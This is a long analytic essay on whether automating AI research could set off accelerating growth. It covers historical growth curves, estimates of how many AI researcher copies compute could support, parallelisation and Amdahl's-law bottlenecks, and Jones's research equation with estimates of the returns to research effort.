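Roodman's margin covers random events and imprecision in fitting the curve, but not the possibility that it's the wrong kind of curve. The model's errors give good reason to think it may be. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, it put the chance of output reaching its actual 1820 level at only about 5 percent. Growth in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even when the fit included data from the preceding years, and since 1990 growth has been surprisingly low. If the model were right, these surprises would be scattered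 at random instead of coming in runs.

Roodman treats his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model must stop working somewhere, and he shows one way it might. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion.

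### Steady acceleration or separate breaks

Garfinkel doubts that there was a long acceleration to extrapolate from. He fitted a curve like Kremer's to the population estimates from 10,000 BC onwards, adding later data step by step, and found no statistically significant acceleration until about 1750. When he gave more weight to longer periods, an acceleration appeared earlier, but that result depended mostly on one estimate of growth between 10,000 BC and 5000 BC.

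He also points out that fitting a curve to the whole record can't settle the question. If population had not grown before 1700 and had then grown by 2 percent a year, the fit would still show faster growth at larger populations, even though the growth rate had changed only once. Archaeologists' counts of radiocarbon-dated remains, such as charcoal, tend to show a burst of population growth in each region around the start of intensive farming, often followed by a long period of little growth or decline.

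Garfinkel leans towards seeing the Industrial Revolution as a separate break, in which some barrier to growth disappeared. Before it, nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Fossil fuels removed that limit on energy. The revolution also began in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people and comparable technology, made little technical progress. That is hard to explain by population size, though Kremer's model covers the world as a whole and doesn't predict which country will industrialise first.

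Christiano replied that if the early data are worthless, they can't count against steady acceleration either. He argued that we should then favor whichever account seemed more likely before we looked at the data, and he prefers one noisy process to several separate regimes, each with its own start date and growth rate. He added that growth rose over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, which doesn't look like a jump between two constant rates. Garfinkel answered that a break could take a few hundred years, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas may explain much of the early rise.

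Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, pointed out that each invention brings large gains at first and then smaller ones as fewer people are left to adopt it. A smooth curve for the whole economy may consist of many such bursts close together, and the bursts could become more or less frequent. If so, whether growth looks like one curve or several regimes depends partly on how closely we look.

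As Garfinkel argues, the data are too weak to establish a steady acceleration over ten thousand years. But a history of separate breaks wouldn't make another one unlikely. Garfinkel thinks that if growth has jumped twice, a simple estimate should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. That estimate doesn't specify when the jump would happen, so it is of little use for forecasting this century. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky accepts that his case would be somewhat weaker if history consisted of separate regimes, but thinks his conclusions would still hold.

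### Can present growth last ten thousand years?

Karnofsky makes another argument, which does not depend on early data. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), he supposes that the world economy keeps growing by 2 percent a year, which doubles it about every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about $3 \times 10^{70}$ times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than $10^{70}$ atoms, and nothing could travel beyond it in that time. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

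He concludes that present growth must be temporary and could end in stagnation, explosion or collapse. An explosion would also be short, because an economy that doubled every year would reach the same limit within about 250 years.

The obvious objection is that economic value depends on more than the amount of material used. One song can be worth more than another without using more material, so people might keep improving their lives with the same resources. Karnofsky discusses this in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. The objection makes the exact date doubtful, but for it to hold, a single atom would have to provide something that people valued more than everything the world now produces.

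The argument shows that growth of a few percent a year can't last forever, but not that growth will speed up before it ends. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year until the year 4000 and then slowly levelled off would be consistent with it. The argument is also very little help in forecasting the next few decades. If we knew only that the present regime would end at some point in the next 82 centuries, with each century equally likely, the chance of its ending in this one would be about 1 percent. Karnofsky needs his separate argument about research AI to make that chance large. He can fairly claim from the argument about atoms that a forecaster who assumes steady growth is making a prediction and has to defend it like anyone else.

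### Precedents for manufactured researchers

On the series view, human-level research AI would be the next acceleration after farming and industry. Each of those removed something that had held growth back, and we can use their timing and size to make a rough forecast of the next change. On the uniqueness view, research AI matters because it would let people manufacture inventors, which has no precedent. Farming only fed more potential inventors, and industry only gave them better tools.

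The two views conflict less than they seem to, because each relies on the other. With Hanson's doubling time of two weeks, output would double 26 times in a year and become about 67 million times larger. No economy could grow that fast while people had to invent, build and manage everything. Hanson recognised this, and mentioned machines that replace most human labour as one way such growth might happen. The most dramatic forecast from the series therefore depends on something like manufactured workers.

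The uniqueness view also relies partly on history, because one reason to expect more artificial researchers to speed up progress is that more people seem to have done so in the past. If Garfinkel is right that early growth owed less to invention than Kremer assumed, and more to things like new crops and cleared land, this reason is weaker, and the view would have to rely more on evidence about modern research.

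The two views conflict over how to make a forecast. Someone who trusts the series can predict a date without using any information about AI, as Roodman did with his curve. Someone who thinks the cause is new has to ask when AI will be able to do research and how much additional researchers would achieve. The second method is better for predicting dates. Von Foerster's curve failed within a decade of its publication, and two of the dates that Hanson's method produced had already passed when he published them. The series is more useful for answering people who think a large change in the growth rate is impossible because nothing like it has ever happened.

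The views also differ over how long the change would take. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Christiano suggested that the wait for a significant acceleration tends to be a small multiple of the economy's current doubling time. If the change from farming to industry took about 300 years, that was a third of the farming economy's doubling time. A third of the present doubling time is about six years, close to Hanson's estimate of under five. But the comparison assumes that everything involved in the change has sped up along with the economy. Children still take as long to grow up as they did in 1700, and if laws, large buildings or people's habits also change at a pace that doesn't depend on economic growth, six years would be far too short.

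## What copying and faster running would do for research

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* describes an imaginary machine that copies people, so nobody would have to wait for new researchers to grow up. Karnofsky borrowed the machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in and two identical people walk out, with all the original's skills and memories. A copy can also start from an earlier state, such as the person as they were in 2015. People can make as many copies as they like, though each costs a noticeable amount.

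One of Karnofsky's examples is Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Some copies of her could try the experiments she has no time for. Others could go into physics, chemistry or computer science and work with the copies who stayed in biology.

Nobody in this thought experiment becomes cleverer or thinks faster, so it isolates the effect of having more people. Karnofsky thinks that with a Duplicator the economy could double every year or even every month, because more output would again support more people, as it did before birth rates fell. In his spreadsheet, output eventually grows too large for the program to display. When he made the population grow at a steady rate instead, the spreadsheet ran for about 1,000 simulated years without that problem.

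The Duplicator leaves open how many copies anyone could afford and how much each additional copy would contribute. For AI, we can roughly estimate how many copies would be affordable.

### How many copies could run

Hardware limits how many copies of a trained AI system can run:

$$\text{copies} = \frac{\text{compute available}}{\text{compute per researcher}}$$

A company can double its workforce of AI researchers by doubling its chips or by finding a way to run each researcher on half the compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares such efficiency gains to population growth. Making the system more capable improves each researcher but doesn't add any.

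Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI reaches expert level in AI research. They count in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of a word long. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives

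$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}$$

or 20 million researchers. A day's research might take ten times more tokens than this or ten times fewer, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier AI companies now employ only thousands of researchers.

Some of the assumptions are generous. Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's systems. They also count every token OpenAI could generate, which would leave nothing for its customers. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the idea that a company would train a digital researcher on a large cluster of chips and then run millions of copies on the same cluster. It predicts that companies will use most of their new compute to serve customers.

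The amount of computation that matches a day of a researcher's work is even less certain. Chan and colleagues took their method from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI tried several measures. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and by that measure OpenAI could have run 80 million digital workers. Counting the tokens that OpenAI's model GPT-5 needed for software tasks gave 2.4 million to 24 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a rough estimate of a human brain's computing power gave only about 100,000. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million, and warned that the estimate applied only to tasks AI could already do.

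The workforce would be large even under much less favourable assumptions. Suppose a company gives 5 percent of its capacity to research, and an expert-level system needs 20 times as much compute as Chan and colleagues assume. Their figure of 20 million researchers would then fall to 50,000. By Epoch AI's rough count, the frontier companies together had about 10,000 employees, not all of them researchers. The hardware is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

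### Software has always been easy to copy

AI Impacts argues that easy copying is not new. Almost every product takes much more work to develop than to reproduce, and software is an extreme case. When someone writes a better audio player, millions of machines can run it, but most of them already have one that is only slightly worse. A new research AI would likewise replace a slightly worse one that was already running in many copies.

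AI Impacts concedes that human-level software would probably have spread fast if it had appeared in 2018, when AI Impacts published this argument, because no other software came close to it. But the software would have been an enormous jump in ability even without copying, which would only have made the effect larger.

A defender of the argument could answer that a slightly worse AI researcher may be much less useful in bulk than a slightly worse audio player because, unlike the player, it needs people to check its work. Suppose a company employs 5,000 human researchers, and each can direct and check the work of ten AI copies. The company can use 50,000 copies, even if its chips could run millions. If the next version makes so few serious mistakes that one person can manage a hundred copies, the company can use 500,000. Once the copies need no supervision, only the hardware limits their number.

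AI Impacts could reply that the need for supervision will probably shrink gradually. Companies already run AI researchers of a sort in large groups. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The first AI to meet the full definition of human-level research AI will therefore replace AI that is nearly as good.

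AI Impacts seems to be right that the useful research workforce probably won't jump from a few thousand to 20 million in a day. But its objection doesn't show that the workforce would keep growing at its old pace. If the number of copies one person could manage rose tenfold each year, the useful workforce would grow a hundredfold in two years. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow by that much. Unlike audio players, copies of a research AI could also work on their own replacement.

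### Why copies are worth less than their number

Research doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of researchers. The basic reason, according to the economist Phil Trammell (2026) in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is that a second identical laboratory may only duplicate the first one's work, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

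AI agents already duplicate each other's work, even when they try not to. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents improving libexpat, software for reading structured files, while sharing their notes and past attempts. Two agents independently chose the same next step and noticed only afterwards. One then posted a note claiming its next task so the others would avoid it, but the other agent would have seen the claim only by rereading the right note. Within 13 minutes, both agents had built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score.

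Copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, because identical minds tend to make the same mistakes. Discussion among the copies may not help much. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) cites findings that agents conform more to larger majorities, that discussion makes their ideas less varied, and that teams settle on compromises worse than their best member's answer. It proposes splitting the agents into separate teams and keeping the best team's solution. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make artificial researchers more varied than a human team, since a neural network is much easier to retrain than a person.

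The third problem is coordination. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which groups of agents had six hours to recreate pandoc, which converts documents between formats, without seeing the original code or using the internet. A single agent's version passed 34 percent of the tests, compared with 51 percent for 128 agents and 55 percent for 1,024. The agents divided the work without a manager, and in the larger groups some came to specialise in reviewing other agents' code or merging it into the shared version.

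Better organisation can recover some of the loss. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents with specialised roles who shared their experience wrote programs that ran 2 to 28 percent faster than those of agents working independently. But organisation can also make results worse. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work in a team in which one agent, the chief executive, could hire up to eight specialists. When they put two other models without this training into the same arrangement, each model's scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

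Economists call the loss from many researchers working at once the stepping-on-toes effect. They usually write it as an exponent:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto L^{\lambda}$$

where $L$ is the number of researchers. If $\lambda$ (lambda) is 1, a hundred times as many researchers make discoveries a hundred times as fast. If it is 0.5, the rate rises by the square root of 100, which is ten. Suppose a company with 2,000 researchers gained 20 million equally good artificial ones. Its workforce would be about 10,000 times as large, but at a lambda of 0.5 it would make discoveries only about a hundred times as fast.

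A hundredfold increase would still be enormous, but the result depends heavily on lambda. If lambda were 0.25, the same workforce would raise the rate only tenfold.

The pandoc experiment gives a very rough estimate of lambda for one kind of work. A group of 128 agents had passed 30 percent of the tests at the half-hour check, while a group of eight did not reach that level until the 90-minute check. Sixteen times as many agents were about three times as fast, which corresponds to a lambda of about 0.4. However, recreating an existing program is a poor stand-in for research, and parts of it may be easier to divide. Small groups working on research problems have had mixed results. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), running four agents at once improved the best score on one task by 21 percent but brought no gain on another, which was to improve the training of a small language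 model.

Historical estimates for AI research are much higher. The ones Chan and colleagues use average 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubled the rate of discovery. That is hard to believe as a permanent rule, because it would make a hundredfold workforce more than 600 times as productive. Compute was also growing rapidly over the same years, as Chan and colleagues point out, so some of the progress attributed to additional researchers may have come from better hardware.

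Trammell has a more basic objection to using any fixed exponent: even a lambda of 0.5 implies that a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast. If a robot factory hired every engineer in the world, its productivity would not double in the next ten minutes, because engineers have to find, make and test each improvement before they can build on it. At any given time, a project can use only so many researchers. Better tools can raise this limit, and it may start higher for artificial researchers than for people, because new copies can begin with the same knowledge and read each other's records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large but limited one-time gain.

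### Many minds or one fast mind

In one day, a thousand researchers work as many hours as one researcher does in a thousand days, but they can't do the same things. The lone researcher can use Monday's result on Tuesday, while the thousand have little time to build on each other's results.

Some research mainly needs many workers, because the work divides easily. Examples are searching a large program for security flaws, testing thousands of compounds against a protein, and reading everything ever published on a disease. Other research has to happen in order. Someone developing a new theory may need to finish the first half to know what the second half is about, and a student can't have someone else learn the difficult parts of physics for them.

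Most large problems involve both work that can be divided among many agents and work that must be done in order. Each step in a proof depends on earlier ones, but nobody knows beforehand which chain of steps will work. Thousands of agents can try different routes, and a discovery on one route can save time on others. The successful route will still take at least as long as it takes to complete its own steps in order.

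Running a mind faster shortens those steps. It also avoids the stepping-on-toes effect, since one researcher who thinks ten times as fast doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Suppose a company could get 900 times as much thinking as one human researcher provides, and that lambda is 0.5. With 900 copies at human speed, it would make discoveries 30 times as fast. With 30 copies, each running at 30 times human speed, it would make them about 164 times as fast, because lambda reduces the gain from extra copies but not the gain from speed. This assumes that the work consists entirely of thinking and that speeding up copies takes no more resources than adding them, though the second assumption is false.

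A chip runs a language model most cheaply when it handles requests from many copies together. Running each copy faster usually reduces the number of copies the chip can handle at a time. In their *Takeoff Forecast*, written for the scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) predicted that in 2027 a leading company could use 5 percent of its compute to run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second each. They thought specialised chips might run a smaller number at up to about 2,000 tokens a second.

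At 400 tokens a second, a model produces words nearly 50 times as fast as Epoch AI estimates people do in their heads. It may not do research 50 times as fast, because it may need more words to do the same work. Chan and colleagues estimate that a day's work takes 500,000 tokens, which the model would produce in about 21 minutes. But at the upper end of Epoch AI's figures for software tasks, a day's work takes 8 million tokens, which would take the model more than five and a half hours.

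Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do an hour's debugging for $1 to $10, when a software engineer cost $50 to $100 an hour. An employer could therefore have paid at least five times the standard price for a faster service without spending more than on the engineer. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the standard price was falling 13-fold a year.

Running faster helps only while more thinking produces better results. It doesn't make up for missing ability, as Vinge's example of a dog thinking for a thousand years illustrates. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that AI agents working on research tasks typically stopped improving after about nine hours. They seemed to lose track of what they had done, and spent more and more of their effort on retries and similar experiments. Running such an agent ten times as fast would only make it stop improving in under an hour. Human-level research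 AI would, by definition, have to keep a long project going, as people do.

### Amdahl's law

Faster thinking would speed up only part of research. A 12-month project might involve nine months of thinking and three of experiments. If AI does the thinking 50 times as fast, those nine months shrink to about five and a half days. The experiments still take three months, so the whole project takes about 3.2 months, making it less than four times as fast.

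Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction $f$ of the work becomes $S$ times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/S}$$

In the example, $f$ is 0.75 and $S$ is 50, so the factor is about 3.8. Even if the thinking took no time, the factor could not exceed $1/(1-f)$, which is 4. Speeding up the thinking further would save at most a few days, while halving the time for the experiments would save six weeks.

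Even a small part of research that AI can't speed up limits how much faster the whole can get. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay criticising the AI 2027 scenario, questions forecasts that AI could make AI research hundreds or thousands of times as fast. In a discussion below the essay, its author imagines 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1 percent of the work. If AI doesn't help with ten of them, at least 1 percent of the work takes as long as before, so research as a whole can't become more than a hundred times as fast.

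One reply in the discussion is that the ten awkward tasks can't keep research slow if the AI is as good as people at every activity and 30 times as fast, because it would do those tasks 30 times as fast too, even if extra copies didn't help with them. This is correct, but only once AI can do all the work. Until then, Amdahl's law is a strong reason to doubt that a system that writes code brilliantly but chooses experiments badly will transform research. Even after that, steps that take time for reasons other than human slowness will still limit the overall speedup.

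Another reply is that Amdahl's law assumes the steps are fixed, but a better researcher might change them. If the AI in our 12-month project used its spare time to design better experiments, and so cut the experiments from three months to one, the project would take about 1.2 months. That is ten times as fast as the original, when the supposed maximum was four times.

Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on this kind of substitution. They assume an AI that makes the coding in AI research about 100 times as fast but leaves people to choose the experiments. A company could then test each experiment for bugs before running it and stop it early once the result was clear. It could also use smaller experiments where possible and concentrate its compute on the most promising project. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that each of these would help by a factor of between 1.2 and 3, and put the overall gain at a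 factor of five, which they call just a guess. The mechanism is plausible, since people have always used more of what is plentiful to save on what is scarce.

To estimate the effect of an AI that can do all of AI research, the forecasters began with researchers who work 30 times as fast but have no more compute for their experiments. They estimated that this would make progress about seven times as fast, and that having 30 times as many researchers would add another factor of three. The difference fits the idea that speed helps more than numbers, though both figures come from informal surveys and the forecasters' own judgement.

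### Steps that take a fixed time

Some steps in research take the same time whoever does them. A study of whether a drug extends the lives of mice may last two or three years, because that is how long mice live. Concrete has to set, and a space probe takes years to reach Saturn.

In AI research, the most important example is the training run. If each new model had to help design the next one, and each needed three months of training, as the largest do now, a company could produce at most four generations a year, even if the design took no time. Buying more chips would let it do more runs at once, but as Trammell points out, a single run consists partly of calculations that can't start until earlier ones finish. So beyond a certain point, only faster chips or better methods can shorten a run.

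Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A company can keep improving a model it already has with shorter additional training, instead of starting again. It can also make training more efficient, so that reaching a given level of ability takes less time. They cite an estimate that better software doubles this efficiency about every four and a half months. At that rate, a model that takes three months to train today would take six weeks on the same chips four and a half months from now. The company may prefer to spend the full three months training a better model, but that delay would be its choice. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go.

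Researchers can also run slow steps in parallel. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes AI agents that teach robots physical tasks. Each agent tests its own idea on its own robot and adopts whatever has worked for the other agents. Using more pairs of agents and robots greatly reduced the time needed to find a reliable method.

Running experiments in parallel can work even when each depends on the last, if researchers know how they would follow up every possible result. Suppose a project needs six experiments in a row, each lasting three months and having two possible outcomes. Done in order, they take 18 months. If the team instead starts every experiment it might need at once, it runs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, or 63 experiments, and finishes in three months. This is very expensive, because the team discards 57 of the results and experiments need compute or equipment no matter how much thinking AI can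 do. It also fails when a result surprises everyone, and surprising results are often the most important ones in research.

Sometimes researchers can avoid the slow step. A good simulation could replace some of the tests in Trammell's robot factory, and a blood test for early signs of ageing could save researchers from waiting out a mouse's whole lifetime. But someone has to check the simulation against real robots and the blood test against real mice at least once, and that check takes as long as before. Research done on computers probably offers more of these shortcuts than biology, because small experiments can be very quick.

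### Arrangements no human team can make

Artificial researchers would differ from human ones in number and speed, and they would also allow some ways of working that no laboratory has been able to use.

Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, another essay by Karnofsky, imagines simulated people who copy themselves hundreds of times to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful version and make many copies of it. Developers could do the same with temporary copies of an AI. If each approach had an independent 1 percent chance of working, 300 copies would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. A human laboratory could not hire 300 people for an afternoon and then keep only the one who succeeded. The method requires a way to recognise success, which is easier for a proof than for a theory of ageing.

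A company could also save the state of a team of copies that was waiting for a result, use its chips for other work, and restart the team when the result came in, with the problem still fresh in its memory. A human team waiting three months for a result still draws salaries, and its members forget details or move on to something else. The company could also speed up or slow down different teams of copies so that each finished its part of a project when the others needed it.

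A copy can go back to an earlier state, as in the Duplicator. If a group has spent weeks on a bad idea, the company can restart one member from before the idea came up and see whether it pursues the same idea again. People find it very hard to forget a theory they have worked on. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* tested a simpler version, in which agents periodically dropped their working history. On one task, a team that did this finished 15 percent ahead of agents who worked in parallel and remembered everything.

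The largest difference may be in education. Every generation of human scientists has to learn calculus from the beginning, and a professor who spends 40 years acquiring good judgement can pass on only part of it. An AI copy can share its notes with the others immediately. If developers then train the underlying model on what that copy has learned, every later copy starts with the skill. Epoch AI suggests that millions of AI workers who learned from experience and shared the results could gain knowledge much faster than people do. Training that cost a million dollars would come to five cents for each of 20 million copies, though any mistake in the training would also reach all of them.

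## Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

Suppose a company automates its research into AI software and ends up with a hundred times as many researchers. If lambda is 0.5, it would make discoveries ten times as fast. This one-off speed-up would fade if the workforce then stopped growing, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose the software's efficiency had been doubling every six months, and that with the same workforce each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The company would make its software ten times as efficient in about eight months, instead of the twenty it would have needed at the old pace. By then progress would have fallen back to the old pace, and it would keep slowing.

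Software that is ten times as efficient can run ten times as many AI researchers on the same chips. If those extra researchers more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, progress will keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI keeps speeding up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. A feedback loop is not enough for this, because a loop only requires that what a system produces today helps it produce more tomorrow, which is true of most technologies.

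Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example. A computer runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months the computer can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress therefore slows down even though the workforce keeps doubling.

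Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half, and the third takes a little over a month. If this pattern continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Progress therefore speeds up if and only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

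### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones published a more general version of this reasoning in 1995. He was writing about the whole economy, but several recent studies apply his equation to AI:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology. For AI, it usually means software efficiency, which is how much research a given amount of compute can do. The left-hand side, $dA/dt$, is the rate at which $A$ improves. $L$ is the number of researchers, and $\delta$ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is. The exponent $\lambda$ measures the stepping-on-toes effect, and $\beta$ (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

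Beta is easier to understand if we divide both sides by $A$, which gives the percentage growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \frac{\delta L^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate falls as $A$ rises. If beta is 1, the rate halves each time technology doubles, as in the company at the start of this section. Technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing too, and Jones thought that population growth had made this possible in the past.

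AI gives the workforce another way to grow. Once AI does all the research, the number of researchers is the compute available for research, $C$, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so that $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

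Better software now has two opposite effects. It raises the growth rate by adding researchers, with a strength of lambda, and lowers it by using up the easier ideas, with a strength of beta. Growth speeds up if lambda is larger than beta. Dividing one by the other gives the returns to research effort:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

This condition doesn't include the amount of compute. A company with twice as many chips would make faster progress from the start, but its progress would still slow down if r were below 1.

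Suppose that lambda is 1, so that twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months:

| Returns to research effort (r) | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3, 2.4 |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 |
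| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 |

Each doubling has twice as many researchers working on it as the last, so it takes half as long as it would if their number had not grown. The five doublings take about 20 months if r is 1.5, 30 months if r is 1, and nearly 60 months if r is 0.7.

Progress could still be very fast for a while if r is below 1. Automation might first bring a large one-off speed-up, which Forethought guesses could cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two months. If the first doubling took 30 days and r were 0.7, the next four would take 40, 54, 73 and 98 days. These five doublings would improve software about 30-fold within a year. Forethought very roughly compares that to the current yearly improvement in leading AI systems from better software, better chips and more spending combined. Progress would be much slower in the following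 years.

### Estimates of r

Economists can estimate r from past human research. If technology grows at a steady rate, growth in the research workforce must offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Lambda times the growth rate of the workforce then equals beta times the growth rate of technology, so r is the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of the workforce.

For example, Forethought cites a study of many families of algorithms in which the median algorithm became 28 percent more efficient each year on large problems. Programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States grew by around 7 percent a year over several decades. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though Forethought warns that this figure is especially doubtful. It also cites Epoch AI's estimates for single fields, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5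 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

Forethought's best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4, which allows for improvements that the estimates leave out, such as new abilities and better ways of using a model after its main training. Forethought then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the amount of hardware stays fixed, because past researchers had more and more compute for their experiments.

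The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They counted published papers in three fields of AI as a measure of research effort, and compared the growth in papers with earlier estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. As Chan and colleagues report, their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9:

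- for image recognition, about 1.3, with a 90 percent interval from 0.73 to 2.09
- for language models, about 1.9, with an interval from 1.07 to 3.21
- for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, an interval from 0.38 to 2.71

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Its lower end is so close to 1 that a modest error in the data could put it below 1, and Ho and Whitfill see several possible sources of error. Papers on language models leave out work in other fields that helped language models improve. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses shortcuts between layers that researchers had developed largely for recognising images. Ho and Whitfill also had only average rates of software progress, so they had to assume that progress was steady.

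They also measured research effort by combining the growth of staff and compute at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, giving compute two-thirds of the weight because it took about two-thirds of research spending. By this measure, research effort grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which implies an r of about 0.96. If research also needs compute in that proportion, and the supply of compute stays fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, the effective value is a third of r. That would put all their estimates below 1.

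The estimate of r could also be too low, because OpenAI's researchers use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at companies. Including universities would lower the growth rate of research effort and so raise r. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more statistics of this kind won't settle the question, and propose experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover.

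An r of about 1.4 is therefore a reasonable central guess if AI labour can replace everything that made past research productive. But the evidence is too weak to rule out 0.7, at which research would not keep speeding itself up, or 2, at which it would.

### A tenfold pace within a year and a half

Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to work out how quickly fully automated research might speed up. Averaged over the three fields, lambda is 1.40 and beta is 1.01, so the growth rate of software efficiency rises in proportion to $A^{0.39}$. Each doubling of efficiency makes progress about 31 percent faster, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. Starting from a doubling of training efficiency every four and a half months, they calculated that the pace would rise tenfold after about 17 months, when a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

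This starts from today's pace. If automation also brought a sudden one-off gain, everything would happen sooner. But the lambda of 1.40 is implausibly high, and Jones's equation normally has a maximum of 1. The ratio r is easier to estimate than lambda and beta separately, so it is worth keeping r at about 1.39 and seeing what a lower lambda would do:

| Lambda | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
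|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | about 17 months | about 360-fold |
| 1 | about 23 months | about 3,900-fold |
| 0.5 | about 44 months | about 15 million-fold |

The last column is a bigger problem for the argument than the delay. For progress to become ten times as fast, r has to stay above 1 throughout that improvement, and it can't do so forever because computers have physical limits. A 360-fold improvement is not unusual. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the compute needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Nobody knows whether software can become 15 million times as efficient on the same chips, so a lambda of 0.5 would make a tenfold speed-up much less likely, even if r started well above 1.

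Forethought thinks there could be a lot of room for improvement. Training AI systems that can do all AI research would probably take far more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, so much more efficient learning seems possible. This is a good reason to think the limit isn't close, but we can't infer from it how quickly improvements would get harder on the way there.

### Diminishing returns and ordinary feedback loops

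In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume each generation of AI will improve on the last by at least a steady proportion. Research in other fields gives us reason to doubt this, because good ideas get harder to find. The computer industry, for instance, has needed many more researchers to keep doubling the density of its chips at the same rate.

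This is a strong objection to Good, who thought the explosion would follow automatically. It is weaker against the argument from Jones's equation, which already includes diminishing returns. Even in the fastest case in the first table, each doubling takes 59 percent more work than the last, but progress still speeds up because the workforce doubles.

Computer hardware shows why growing difficulty would not necessarily stop automated research from speeding itself up. Forethought cites an estimate that the price of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of total spending on hardware research, though it thinks this figure may be somewhat too high. At that rate, each halving took only about 10 percent more research effort than the one before. If each doubling in chip performance had itself added 10 percent to research effort, the industry could have kept up its pace without spending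 more on research.

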